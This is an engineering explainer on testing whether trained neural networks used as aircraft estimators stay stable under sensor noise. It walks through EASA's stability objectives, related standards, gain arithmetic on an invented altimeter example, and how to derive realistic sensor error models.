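# Stability of trained neural networks under sensor noise: testing and documenting it across an operational design domain

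## What does it mean for a trained model to be stable under noise?

The stability of a trained neural network is the degree to which its output stays within a stated tolerance when its input measurements fluctuate. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which training sets using example data. Engineers use these networks in machines as estimators and controllers. An estimator infers a quantity, such as an aircraft's height or the remaining life of a bearing, from measurements. A controller turns measurements into a command to a machine, such as a rudder angle or a motor current, and may be a network or a hand-written algorithm.

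Both depend on sensors, and sensor readings are noisy, meaning they vary even when the quantity being measured does not change. Stability under noise concerns how much of that variation reaches the output. This matters most when someone must write an assurance case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

Much of the standard vocabulary comes from aviation, where the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published definitions in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The guidance does not currently accept networks that keep learning in service, so the object under test is a fixed function. A fixed function without internal memory always gives the same output for the same input. If such a network's height estimate jitters while the aircraft stands still, the jitter came in through the sensors.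 EASA also distinguishes the trained model, which is the network at the end of training, from the inference model, which is the version developers convert to run on the target computer. Conversion can round off or remove some of the network's internal numbers, so a stability result for the trained model does not automatically hold for the inference model.

### Where the model has to work

A network has to be shown stable only under the conditions set out in its operational design domain (ODD), not for every conceivable input, which would be impossible. EASA, which adapted the term from a standard for automated road vehicles, defines the ODD as a set of operating parameters together with the range and distribution of each. The ODD should also record where one parameter limits another.

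The calculations use an invented example, a network that estimates the height of a small uncrewed aircraft from a radar altimeter reading, the vertical speed and the pitch. The altimeter times a radio echo from the ground, and pitch is the angle of the nose above or below the horizon. The ODD covers heights of 0 to 60 m, pitches of −5° to 10°, and surfaces of dry asphalt, grass or standing water. Altimeter error must not shift the network's output by more than 0.80 m.

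The surface is part of the ODD even though the network has no input for it. It affects the network only through the altimeter, because asphalt, grass and water return different echoes. A tester who varied the three inputs but not the surface would miss part of the domain.

Suppose most flights are over grass, at middling heights and nearly level. A height of 25 m over grass at 2° of pitch is then a nominal case, one from the ordinary and frequent part of the ODD. The same height and pitch over standing water is an edge case, which is extreme or rare on one parameter. A height of 1 m over standing water at 10° of pitch is a corner case, which is extreme or rare on at least two parameters. Edge and corner cases together are called boundary cases. A height of 65 m lies outside the ODD, so it is none of these. Testers can also divide the ODD into regions called ODD cells and report on each separately.

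Not everyone uses these words the same way. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), a research report for EASA, describes a usage in the literature in which an edge case stops being one once the designers have taken it into account. EASA's definition depends on how rare the condition is, so an ODD needs distributions as well as limits. The limits in the example show that 60 m is extreme, but not whether standing water is rare.

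Singular points need separate attention. EASA takes the term from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function is undefined or stops being well behaved. Compass heading has one at north, where 359.9° and 0.1° are almost the same direction but differ numerically by 359.8. Strictly, the definition also covers every kink in a function, and many common networks consist of flat pieces joined at a great many kinks. Most of these kinks are harmless, and the problems arise where the required function, or the encoding of its inputs, jumps or switches.

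There is still no settled way to write an ODD for a learned component. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), a paper from the German Aerospace Center, offers a framework for doing so, citing the lack of further guidance for developers on these concepts. EASA (2026) has also put a proposed Issue 03 of its guidance out for comment until 12 August. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, a way of training controllers by trial and error, and may change the definitions in Issue 02.

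### Local stability and gain

Write f for the network, x for a reference input and x′ for the same input with a disturbance added. The difference x′ − x is the perturbation. A perturbation model is the set, or the probability distribution, of perturbations that a test or proof covers. Given such a set P(x) around x and a tolerance ε, the network is locally stable at x if

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ ε for every x′ in P(x).

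EASA's glossary has nearly the same formula, with the perturbation set written as a distance: if ‖x′ − x‖ < δ, then ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < ε. This resembles the textbook definition of continuity, which can mislead readers. Continuity requires only that some δ exists for each ε, however small. Practically every network used for estimation is continuous, including ones that no engineer would accept, because δ may be as small as a millionth of a metre. A stability claim is meaningful only if someone has fixed both numbers beforehand, δ from the size of the sensor's noise and ε from the change in output that the machine can tolerate.

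A single distance δ is also a problem because the height estimator's inputs are in metres, metres per second and degrees, which cannot be meaningfully added together. Setting a separate limit for each input avoids this and makes the perturbation set a box.

Gain connects the size of the input error to the size of the output error. It is the ratio

|f(x′) − f(x)| / |x′ − x|,

and its largest value over a region, usually written L, is the Lipschitz constant there. It follows at once that the output change is at most L times the input change. Suppose for the sake of arithmetic that the altimeter can be wrong by 0.50 m. Where the gain from altimeter to output is nowhere above 1.2, the estimate shifts by at most 0.60 m and meets the requirement. A steady gain of 2 would shift it by 1.00 m and fail. The break-even gain is 0.80 / 0.50 = 1.6.

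Keeping L at or below 1.6 is sufficient for stability but not necessary. An estimator could have a gain of 1 everywhere except at one spot, where the output rises 0.10 m as the reading changes by 1 mm. The gain at that spot is 100, so the bound on the output shift is 100 × 0.50 m = 50 m, which is too loose to be useful. The true worst shift is about 0.60 m, which is acceptable. A high Lipschitz constant is therefore a reason to look closer, not proof of instability.

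With several noisy inputs the contributions add up. If L₁, L₂ and L₃ are the largest gains from altimeter, vertical speed and pitch within the box, the output change is at most

L₁|Δ altimeter| + L₂|Δ vertical speed| + L₃|Δ pitch|.

The 0.80 m limit in the example covers only the altimeter's share. Errors in the other two inputs would need their own allowances.

### Other things that go by the name of stability

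EASA's glossary also defines the stability of a *learning algorithm*, which means that the model it produces changes little when the training data change. To test this, a developer trains one network on the original data and another on a copy with some points replaced, mislabelled or made noisier, then compares their outputs for the same input. EASA lists other sources of variation too, including the random numbers from which training starts. Local stability, by contrast, concerns how one network's output differs between two inputs.

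Neither property implies the other. Two training runs might yield smooth height estimators that disagree by 2 m at a height of 40 m. Conversely, every run might yield an estimator whose output changes sharply in the same region of input, because the training data have a gap there.

Control engineers use "stable" differently, to describe a closed loop in which the controller's commands change the state of the machine and the sensors then measure that changed state. The loop is stable if the state stays bounded or settles down. This definition depends on how the state changes over time, and EASA's formula does not include time. For example, a controller meant to hold an aircraft at a fixed height might have its sign wrong, so that it commands a climb of 0.1 m/s for every metre the aircraft is too high. Half a metre of sensor noise changes the command by only 0.05 m/s, so the controller would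 meet a fairly strict tolerance. But if the aircraft follows the commands, its deviation from the set height doubles about every seven seconds, so the loop is unstable.

Of the terms related to stability, robustness has the least settled meaning. Here it means maintaining the required performance in adverse or abnormal conditions. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021), a survey, applies the term to perturbations both in the design phase and in operation, which merges the stability of the learning algorithm with that of the trained model. The MLEAP Consortium found no definition of algorithmic stability in ISO and IEC standards, which use "robustness" to mean maintaining performance under any circumstances. The consortium reads EASA as distinguishing the two terms by type of input, with stability applying to regular inputs and robustness to adverse ones.

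Those categories overlap, because EASA wants stability checked at singular points and in edge and corner cases, and it also counts these cases among the adverse conditions for robustness. It is clearer to distinguish the tests by what they compare. A stability test compares one output with another, while a robustness test compares performance with a requirement. Suppose that standing water made the altimeter in the example read 3 m too high, and that this error carried through to the network's output. Small fluctuations around the wrong reading might change the output very little. The estimator would then be stable over water, but its error would make it useless for landing there.

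### Stability is not accuracy

A stability figure is of little use without an accuracy figure, because stability alone is very easy to achieve. For example, a network that outputs 30 m for every input has zero gain and meets any stability tolerance, but it is wrong by 30 m near the ground and at the top of the ODD.

When the aircraft climbs 2 m, a correct height estimate must rise by 2 m, far beyond the 0.80 m tolerance. This is not an error, because the tolerance applies to changes in the reading while the true height stays the same. A tester therefore cannot treat one of two neighbouring flight log entries as a noisy version of the other without knowing that the aircraft did not move between them.

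Accuracy also sets a lower limit on the gain. If the radar beam were narrow and the ground flat, the correct height would be the altimeter reading times the cosine of the pitch. That factor lies between 0.985 and 1 over the pitch range of the ODD, so even a perfect estimator would pass on nearly all of a 0.50 m altimeter error. If a requirement allowed a shift of only 0.30 m, no accurate estimator that relies on a single altimeter reading could meet it. In level flight, the reading goes from 0 to 60 m in 120 steps of 0.50 m, and an output that moved by at most 0.30 m per step would cover no more than 36 m of the 60. An estimator that also received earlier readings could do better, since averaging removes part of the random error.

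It makes a difference, then, whether a test compares the noisy output f(x′) with the reference output f(x) or with the true value y. Take a true height of 20.0 m. If the network gives 22.0 m for the clean reading and 22.3 m for the noisy one, the shift is 0.3 m and the stability test is passed with an error of 2.3 m. If it gives 20.7 m and then 19.6 m, the shift of 1.1 m fails the test although the second estimate is closer to the truth than the first. The error under noise can never exceed the shift plus the error on the clean input:

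|f(x′) − y| ≤ |f(x′) − f(x)| + |f(x) − y|.

A requirement on total error can accordingly be split into a stability budget and an accuracy budget, each with its own test.

A tester can compute the reference output for any input without knowing the true height, and so can generate as many pairs as computing time allows. True values, by contrast, have to come from a simulator or a better instrument, and the instrument has errors of its own. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) allows for such errors in its description of learning from examples, where the recorded value may be the true value plus a small term for measurement or annotation noise.

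Reference inputs from real flights have the same weakness, because only a simulator supplies a reading known to be clean. A logged altimeter reading already contains noise, perhaps the full 0.50 m, so a tester who adds another 0.50 m may produce an input that is 1.00 m from the clean reading or equal to it.

A controller's output often has no true value to score it against, because several rudder commands may work equally well at a given moment. A tester can still measure how far noise shifts the command, but whether the shift matters depends on how the aircraft responds.

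## What do regulators and standards ask for?

EASA's concept paper is non-binding guidance with separate objectives for stability and robustness. EASA proposed formal specifications on trustworthy AI in November 2025 but had reported no final decision on them by September 2026. The aviation industry's own standard for machine learning was still in preparation when its publisher last reported on it, and the relevant ISO and space documents are voluntary. The EU's AI Act is binding, but it applies to aircraft only indirectly and sets no numerical limit on the effect of noise.

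### The stability objectives in EASA's guidance

EASA's guidance sets numbered objectives for the applicant, the company seeking approval. Each objective comes with an "anticipated means of compliance", a method that the agency expects to accept. Objectives labelled LM concern the learning process, and those labelled IMP concern implementation on the target computer. Five of these objectives cover stability and robustness.

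| Objective | What the applicant examines | Disturbances and cases to include |
|---|---|---|
| LM-11 | Stability of the learning algorithm | Replaced, noisy or mislabelled training data; random starting values; choice of training method and settings |
| LM-12 | Stability of the trained model | Expected input fluctuations, such as sensor noise, over the whole ODD: nominal cases, singular points, edge and corner cases |
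| LM-13 | Robustness of the trained model | Adverse conditions: singular points, edge or corner cases, out-of-distribution inputs, "adversarial" cases |
| IMP-09 | Stability of the inference model | As for LM-12 |
| IMP-10 | Robustness of the inference model | Adverse conditions: edge or corner cases, out-of-distribution inputs |

EASA's objective LM-11 calls for an analysis, which EASA also connects with the repeatability of training. A company could satisfy LM-11 without adding noise to a sensor reading in flight.

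Sensor noise falls under LM-12, which requires the applicant to carry out and document a verification. For the height estimator in the earlier example, a tester would disturb the altimeter reading at 25 m over grass, but also over standing water, near 0 m and 60 m, and at both ends of the pitch range. EASA limits this to "anticipated" perturbations, so an altimeter fault that produced a reading of 500 m would fit better under LM-13, which covers adverse conditions.

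Some of the tests under LM-13 go beyond the ODD and use out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the training data. A height of 65 m would probably be one. EASA also considers formal methods, which prove properties of a network mathematically, promising for this objective, but notes that they appear to work only for local evaluations. It suggests using an optimisation technique such as mixed-integer linear programming to search for inputs that make the network behave incorrectly. The developer could then add those inputs to the training data and retrain the network.

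EASA makes this suggestion under LM-13, not LM-12, although searching for the worst input within the range of the sensor's noise is a stability test. Nothing in LM-12 prevents an applicant from using the same tools there. Retraining produces a different network, so the earlier stability results no longer apply. EASA warns that retraining may also invalidate the test data, in which case the applicant needs a new independent set.

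EASA expected the MLEAP project to provide further detail on LM-13 and IMP-10, and said the project aimed to identify concrete means of compliance. It stated no such expectation for LM-12 or IMP-09, so the only guidance on them in Issue 02 is the short text of the objectives themselves.

### What the applicant has to decide

LM-12 gives no noise level, tolerance, number of test cases or measure of coverage. Under another objective, LM-02, the applicant should specify the stability metrics and their acceptable levels in the training requirements. EASA adds that acceptable levels generally depend on the use case, and that the size of the perturbation should be representative of the ODD.

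This leaves an applicant little choice of noise level. If an altimeter can be wrong by 0.50 m, the applicant could not reasonably test with 0.05 m of noise and claim to have met the objective. The applicant has much more freedom in choosing the tolerance, which could be 0.80 m or 2 m, and EASA would judge that figure by how the aircraft uses the estimate.

This freedom is reasonable because an error that matters in the last metre of a landing may be harmless in level flight at 50 m. But it also means two applicants can both report a stable network when one has allowed more than twice the output shift of the other. EASA reduces this risk by asking applicants to explain in their planning documents how they selected and validated their requirements, so the authority can dispute a lenient tolerance before anyone has seen the test results.

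EASA also gives no rule for handling isolated failures. The formula in its glossary must hold for every perturbation within the limit, so a single exception violates it. But if 3 of 10,000 noisy inputs shift the estimate by more than 0.80 m, LM-12 does not specify whether the applicant must retrain the network, narrow the ODD or argue that the failures are too rare to matter.

Coverage is the hardest of these to define precisely. Under LM-16, the applicant confirms that verification of the trained model is complete. EASA asks for coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters for performance and of the whole ODD for stability, but it does not specify a unit for measuring stability coverage.

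In the height example, suppose a tester divides height into six bands and pitch into five, and keeps the three surfaces, which makes 6 × 5 × 3 = 90 combinations. Thirty well-chosen tests can pair every height band with every pitch band, and each surface with every height band and every pitch band. These tests meet the pairwise goal but leave 60 combinations untested, perhaps including low flight over standing water with the nose high.

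Taken literally, "the whole ODD" means every point in it, which no finite number of tests can cover because height varies continuously. A more practical reading would require at least one test in each of the 90 cells, though a single input is weak evidence about a cell that spans 10 m of height. The applicant therefore has to define coverage as well as achieve it, and methods for choosing test cases define it differently.

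The corresponding checklist for the inference model, in IMP-12, repeats the pairwise goal for performance but has no item on stability coverage. IMP-09 still requires verification throughout the ODD, but a reviewer who used only the checklist could overlook this.

EASA also asks for less when a company buys a network instead of training one. It drops LM-02, and with it the request for stability metrics and acceptable levels, but keeps the stability tests. If the seller supplies a version that is ready to run on the target computer, EASA drops LM-12 and LM-13 too, leaving IMP-09 and IMP-10. EASA still expects the buyer to write general requirements for the component, and the buyer would have to derive a tolerance from those. For LM-11, the buyer may rely on the seller's documentation if it is sufficient.

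### Checking the converted model

IMP-09 repeats LM-12 almost word for word for the converted model. EASA wants developers to deal during the training phase with any optimisation that alters the model's behaviour, such as removing some of its weights. The applicant then verifies the altered network under LM-12. Later steps, such as changing the number format, should preserve the model's behaviour within a tolerance that the applicant states under IMP-01.

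That conversion tolerance has a direct connection with stability. Write g for the inference model and f for the trained model, and suppose that their outputs never differ by more than τ for the same input. Then

|g(x′) − g(x)| ≤ |g(x′) − f(x′)| + |f(x′) − f(x)| + |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ |f(x′) − f(x)| + 2τ.

Conversion can therefore add at most 2τ to the output shift. If altimeter noise moves the trained model's estimate by up to 0.60 m and the limit is 0.80 m, a conversion error τ of up to 0.10 m is acceptable. At 0.15 m the bound rises to 0.90 m. The inference model may still pass, but the applicant has to measure its output shift to show that.

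The argument depends on τ holding for noisy inputs as well as clean ones. EASA mentions, as one check, running both versions on the same test data and comparing the results. If those data contain only clean readings, the comparison cannot establish τ for noisy inputs. Direct testing under IMP-09 avoids this problem. An applicant who verifies all the model's properties on the target computer can also skip the IMP-07 analysis of how that computer differs from the one used for training.

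### From guidance to rules

EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on AI trustworthiness, on 10 November 2025. An NPA is a draft that EASA publishes for comment before it adopts new regulatory material. According to the full title given in the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), this one covers detailed specifications, acceptable means of compliance and guidance material. Acceptable means of compliance are not binding even after adoption, so an applicant may propose another method but must then show that it satisfies the rule.

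EASA's terms of reference for this rulemaking use Concept Paper Issue 02 as the basis, so any stability provisions in the new specifications will probably come from LM-12 and its companions. Their wording may still change. In slides from November 2025, EASA had already moved some of the paper's ethics objectives to the material on human factors, while keeping others as they were. Applicants should therefore not cite LM-12 as the text of the proposed specification.

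The NPA also cannot affect most approvals without a second proposal. EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that the NPA is a general framework for all aviation sectors and that a second NPA would link it to the existing regulations. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that the agency planned the second proposal for 2026. When EASA (2026) listed its recent work for a conference of aviation authorities in September, it included the first NPA but neither a second one nor a decision.

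The September paper also suggests that authorities could ask applicants whether their validation evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how they have verified generalisation and robustness. It does not list stability separately. However, the summary is short and robustness may include stability, so the omission is weak evidence that EASA has changed its position.

EASA is developing Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper separately and calls it the last concept paper planned under its current roadmap. It extends the guidance to advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent. Noise would matter more in such operations because nobody on board could notice a jittering height estimate and disregard it. Issue 02 remains the settled version until EASA finalises Issue 03.

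### The joint industry standard

Regulators often rely on industry standards for technical detail. EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, and SAE International, an engineering association, are jointly preparing the one for machine learning in aircraft, ED-324/ARP6983. Their committee, formed in 2019, had published a statement of concerns and a taxonomy by August 2025, according to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the two organizations' slides for a meeting with the US Federal Aviation Administration.

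Those slides gave June 2026 as the target for publishing the standard. In mid-2025, the list of deliverables on the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, appears to have given December 2026. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on the draft from 1 August until mid-September 2025.

EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (June 2026) lists ED-324 among the standards still under development. The report covers 2025, so the standard may have been published since then. Applicants should check its status with EUROCAE before citing it, and should not treat the consultation draft's provisions as final.

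Developers who train controllers by reinforcement learning may have to wait longer for guidance. EUROCAE lists a separate report on reinforcement learning, including an analysis of the gaps in ED-324, with a target date of June 2027. Supporting information for ED-324 itself has the same target date. ED-324 alone is therefore unlikely to answer these developers' questions about noise.

### ISO, space and EU documents

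The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks in any industry. Part 1, from 2021, is a technical report that surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods of assessment. Part 2, from 2023, sets out a methodology for using formal methods and includes stability among the properties they can check. The series is voluntary. It gives more guidance on how to verify a property than on how much noise to allow, so the user still has to choose the region of inputs and the acceptable change in output.

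ISO/PAS 8800:2024 covers safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It deals with unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by inadequate outputs of AI components, design errors or random hardware faults. A network's output would count as inadequate if it jumped under ordinary sensor noise. The document is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue before a full international standard exists. ISO cannot make it compulsory, but a car maker can require suppliers to follow it by contract.

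*Characterisation of AI*, published by the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, reviews standards including ISO/PAS 8800. It also illustrates how testing can miss edge cases when a model behaves poorly between the tested points. The same concern applies if LM-12 is read cell by cell, because one good result could then stand for a large region.

The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS) covers machine learning in a handbook, ECSS-E-HB-40-02A, and only its standards contain requirements that a customer can impose in a contract. ECSS (2024) drew on aviation sources for parts of the handbook, including EASA's classification of AI and a diagram of the assurance life cycle from the EUROCAE and SAE committee's statement of concerns. Agreement between the handbook and aviation guidance is therefore weak evidence that the two sectors reached the same conclusions independently.

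The AI Act is the only one of these texts with direct legal force. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Sensor noise can reasonably count as one of these. The act does not specify the appropriate level, but Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the levels of accuracy and robustness against which the provider tested the system.

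Most of the rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 or 2 August 2027, according to the Council of the EU. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

For aircraft, Article 15 does not apply to the manufacturer directly. Instead, Article 108 of the act amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that lawmakers must take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when they write aviation rules. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to those requirements. The manufacturer of a height estimator for aircraft should therefore look to EASA's rulemaking for its obligations, as well as to the Omnibus dates. Motor vehicles have a similar arrangement under their own legislation.

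### Where the vocabularies conflict

ISO/IEC 24029 treats stability as one aspect of robustness, whereas EASA treats the two as separate properties. The AI Act requires robustness but has no stability requirement. A supplier could truthfully report "robustness verified to ISO/IEC 24029-2" after proving only that small input changes produce small output changes. An aviation customer might assume that the report also covers fog, snow and out-of-distribution inputs, because EASA's robustness objective, LM-13, covers them.

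"Adversarial" is just as likely to mislead, because EASA and the AI Act use it differently. For EASA, adversarial test cases are any cases that do not come from the requirements but may affect the expected behaviour, including unusual combinations of readings that involve no attack. Article 15 of the AI Act uses the term for inputs designed to cause a mistake, and covers them under cybersecurity. A security team that tested only for deliberate attacks could leave part of LM-13 unmet.

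Road-vehicle standards and EASA also define the ODD at different levels. In road-vehicle standards, it describes where and when the automated driving system may drive the vehicle. EASA defines the ODD for the component that contains the network, and uses "operational domain" for the complete system. A road-vehicle ODD might specify dry motorways by day without giving the range of readings a particular network receives. A tester who used such an ODD for LM-12 would have no limits from which to derive edge cases.

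A company that deals with several authorities can avoid most of these misunderstandings by stating the inputs, the perturbation model, the tolerance and the comparison it made. For example, the statement "Over grass, an altimeter error of up to 0.50 m shifts the height estimate by at most 0.80 m" means the same under all of these texts, whether the authority calls the property stability or robustness.

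## Which input disturbances should be tested, and how large should they be?

The altimeter error of 0.50 m in the earlier examples was an assumption. A real applicant must derive this figure from the sensor, and one number is rarely enough, because a network may respond differently to an error that fluctuates than to one that stays constant. The perturbation model should include every error that engineers expect the sensor to produce in normal service.

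### The forms of sensor error

In the table, x is the true value, z is the reading and e is the error, each at time t. The altimeter figures in the last column are invented.

| Disturbance | Formula or description | Example for the altimeter |
|---|---|---|
| White noise | z = x + n, with a new random n for every reading | The reading flickers around the true height |
| Bias | z = x + b, with b constant | It reads 0.20 m too high all day |
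| Scale error | z = (1 + s)x | At s = 0.01, it reads 0.01 m too high at 1 m and 0.60 m too high at 60 m |
| Slow drift | z = x + rt, or a bias that wanders at random | The error grows by 0.01 m a minute as the sensor warms up |
| Quantisation | z = x rounded to the nearest multiple of a step q | The reading moves in steps of 0.05 m |
| Spike | z = x + A at isolated moments | A single reading is 5 m too high |
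| Dropout | No reading arrives, and the software substitutes a value | The reading stays at 20 m while the aircraft descends |
| Delay | z(t) = x(t − d) | At 2 m/s of descent, a delay of 0.1 s makes it read 0.20 m too high |
| Timing jitter | As for delay, but d changes between readings | The same descent looks uneven |
| Error correlated over time | e(t) = φ·e(t − Δt) + w, with a new random w each time | It reads too high for many seconds, then too low |
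| Error correlated between channels | One cause shifts several inputs together | Low supply voltage affects both height and pitch |

Researchers do not name disturbances consistently. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (Brandt, Puetz et al., 2026), a benchmark that adds sensor faults to the inputs of learned estimators, uses "drift" for an error that grows across the input window, while *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg et al., 2026) uses it for a constant offset. A test plan should therefore give each disturbance's formula as well as its name.

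How an error behaves over time matters most for a network that reads a series of past measurements. Averaging 100 readings cuts the standard deviation of white noise to a tenth but leaves a bias unchanged. A network that smooths its inputs can therefore do well in a test with only white noise and still pass a bias through to its output in full.

Many real errors lie between these extremes. In the formula for time correlation, each error keeps a fraction φ = e^(−Δt/T) of the previous one, where Δt is the time between readings and T is the correlation time. *Analytic Method for Estimating Aircraft Fix Displacement from Gyroscope's Allan-Deviation Parameters* (2022) combines white noise with an error of this type to model aircraft gyroscopes, which measure rotation. The correlation time in its example is 10 hours, so the correlated error is practically a constant bias during a short flight.

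Testers often disturb one input at a time, so they can easily overlook correlation between channels. Brandt and colleagues test this way, which helps to locate a weakness but cannot show what happens when several inputs go wrong together. Windmann and colleagues mention one such case, a buoy on which low battery voltage affected every thermistor (a type of temperature sensor).

Before choosing magnitudes for spikes and dropouts, engineers need to decide whether to reject them before they reach the network. An accurate height estimator that uses only the current readings cannot distinguish a 5 m spike from a real 5 m change in height, so it will fail a 0.80 m tolerance. A check in front of the network can reject implausible jumps. If engineers add one, the test should include it, and the perturbation model needs only the spikes small enough to pass it.

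The size of the error during a dropout depends on what the software substitutes for the missing reading. If it repeats the last reading for one second during a descent at 2 m/s, the error reaches 2 m. If it substitutes zero, the input is the same as for an aircraft on the ground.

### Data sheets, calibration and benchmarks

Published benchmarks are a poor source of disturbance sizes. Brandt and colleagues scale their faults to the spread of each signal so that the same settings fit every sensor, and their largest bias is three standard deviations. If the heights in the example had a standard deviation of 15 m, the biases would range from 2.25 m at the mildest of the 20 severity steps to 45 m at the most severe. Both are far larger than an altimeter bias of 0.20 m.

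Windmann and colleagues chose their largest magnitudes to make datasets comparable, rather than basing them on how often such faults occur. They advise users to validate a model against recorded faults from the system it will run on. They also cite biases of 1.2% to 60% of the nominal value from the aerospace literature, a range too wide to determine what bias to test for a particular sensor.

The sensor's data sheet is a better starting point, but its figures usually need converting. *Allan Deviation*, from the manufacturer Inertial Sense, gives specifications for an inertial measurement unit (IMU), which combines gyroscopes with accelerometers. It lists an angle random walk of 0.10 °/√hr for the gyroscope, which describes white noise, and a bias instability of 1.5 °/hr, which describes slow wander.

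To find the standard deviation of the white noise on one reading, the tester divides the angle random walk by the square root of the time the reading covers. An angle random walk of 0.10 °/√hr equals 0.00167 °/√s, so at 100 readings per second the standard deviation is 0.00167 / √0.01 = 0.0167 °/s, or 60 °/hr. Using the bias instability as the noise on each reading would make the added noise 40 times too weak.

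Inertial Sense measured these values on a motionless, vibration-free unit at 25 °C. Conditions in flight are harsher. *Motor Angular Speed Preintegration for Multirotor UAV State Estimation* (2026) reports propeller vibration of more than 5 m/s², about half the acceleration due to gravity, in the accelerometer readings of a small aircraft. Data-sheet noise is therefore better treated as a minimum.

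Calibration measures the individual sensor against a more accurate reference. An engineer could hold the altimeter at several surveyed heights above each surface and record a few thousand readings at each height. The mean error gives the bias there, and the spread gives the noise. One session is not enough, because the bias may differ the next day. *Learning IMU Bias with Diffusion Model* (2025) lists temperature, impacts and vibration among the influences on an IMU, and reports that its bias changes when it is switched off and on again.

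### Allan variance

A single standard deviation cannot separate white noise from slow wander. For inertial sensors, engineers separate them with the Allan variance, which measures how much the sensor's average output changes from one period to the next. They leave the sensor motionless for hours, divide the recording into blocks of length τ and average each block. If Ω̄ₖ is the average of block k, the Allan variance is

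σ²(τ) = ½ · mean of (Ω̄ₖ₊₁ − Ω̄ₖ)².

They repeat this for many block lengths and plot the square root, the Allan deviation, against τ on logarithmic scales.

On a log-log plot of Allan deviation against averaging time τ, white noise produces a line with a slope of −1/2. If the noise has coefficient N, its average over a block of length τ has variance N²/τ. The difference between two independent averages has twice that variance, and the factor of ½ in the definition of the Allan variance cancels the doubling. The Allan deviation is therefore N/√τ, so an engineer can read N from the line at τ = 1 s.

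Slow wander instead raises the Allan deviation as blocks get longer, because the sensor has more time to change between averages. For a bias that takes random steps with coefficient K, the Allan deviation is K√(τ/3), which rises with a slope of +1/2 on a log-log plot. *Noise modeling and analysis of an IMU-based attitude sensor* (2016) reads K at τ = 3 s, where the square root equals 1, extending the rising line to that point if necessary. The flat part of the curve between the falling and rising lines gives the bias instability.

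*Towards Navigation-Grade and Deployable Optomechanical Accelerometry* (2025) applies the method to a new accelerometer. The falling line gives white noise of 89.2 µg/√Hz, where 1 µg is a millionth of the acceleration due to gravity. The curve reaches its minimum at 579 s, and the paper derives a bias instability of 20.3 µg from that minimum. Averaging this sensor's output for longer than about ten minutes would therefore make the average less steady.

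Allan variance analysis has two limits that matter for stability tests. A constant bias does not affect the curve, because it cancels when one average is subtracted from the next (*Using Inertial Sensors for Position and Orientation Estimation*, 2017), so an engineer still has to find it by calibration. The results also depend on judgement, because in the standard procedure people identify the straight parts of the curve (*Conservative Estimation of Inertial Sensor Errors Using Allan Variance Data*, 2023).

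### Residuals from logged data

To capture vibration in flight, which data sheets and recordings from a motionless sensor miss, testers can use logged residuals, the differences between recorded readings and a reference. *MILUV* (2025), a dataset of indoor drone flights, uses reference data on each drone's position and orientation to calculate what a perfect IMU would have measured, subtracts this from the recorded readings, and smooths the result to obtain the bias. Testers should also keep the unsmoothed residuals, because smoothing removes the fast noise.

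Errors in the reference enlarge the residuals. If the altimeter and reference errors are independent, their variances add, so a tester can subtract the reference's error variance from the variance of the residuals. For example, if the standard deviation is 0.10 m for the residuals and 0.03 m for the reference errors, it is √(0.10² − 0.03²) = 0.095 m for the altimeter errors. With a poor reference, this correction would be too large to trust.

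### Camera noise

Each pixel of a camera image is a measurement, and bright pixels are noisier than dark ones. Light arrives as separate photons, and the number that reach a pixel during one exposure varies at random. This count follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The electronics add read noise, which is there even in complete darkness and which engineers usually model as Gaussian. The Poisson–Gaussian model adds the two variances:

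σ² = aμ + b,

where μ is the pixel's mean brightness, a sets the strength of the photon noise and b is the variance of the read noise.

Suppose that brightness runs from 0 to 1, with a = 0.001 and b = 0.0001. The standard deviation of the noise is then 0.01 for a black pixel, 0.02 at a brightness of 0.3 and 0.03 at 0.8. Adding Gaussian noise of 0.02 to every pixel would make the noise twice as strong as the camera's own in black areas and a third too weak at a brightness of 0.8. A tester could then see failures in dark areas that the camera would never cause, and miss failures in bright areas that it would. *RPG-VST* (2026), a paper on removing noise from raw images, also describes real camera noise as far more complex than a single global noise level.

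Testers should add noise to the raw sensor values, where the formula applies, before the camera fills in missing colours from neighbouring pixels and adjusts the brightness. Those steps spread errors between pixels and change the size of those errors. *RAW-Adapter* (2025) observes that earlier vision benchmarks mostly corrupt the processed image instead.

Bhatt and Kaiser (2025) measured a and b in *Closing the Real-to-Synthetic Gap with SNIC* by photographing a plain poster board in even daylight. They took pairs of images at many exposures and subtracted one image in each pair from the other, which cancels the scene and leaves the noise. They plotted the variance against the mean brightness and fitted a straight line, whose slope is a and whose intercept is b.

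This procedure underestimated the noise of an iPhone 11 Pro. The phone smooths uniform areas even in its raw files, so pictures of the poster were less noisy than pictures of textured scenes at the same settings. Bhatt and Kaiser had to correct the model with textured images. Other sensors with built-in filtering could cause the same error, so calibration inputs should resemble those the sensor receives in service.

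### Errors that depend on the place in the ODD

Lidar and radar measure distance from reflected laser light and radio waves, so their errors depend on what reflects the signal. The echo weakens with distance, which makes its arrival time harder to measure. The beam also spreads, so the echo from rough or sloping ground comes from points at several distances.

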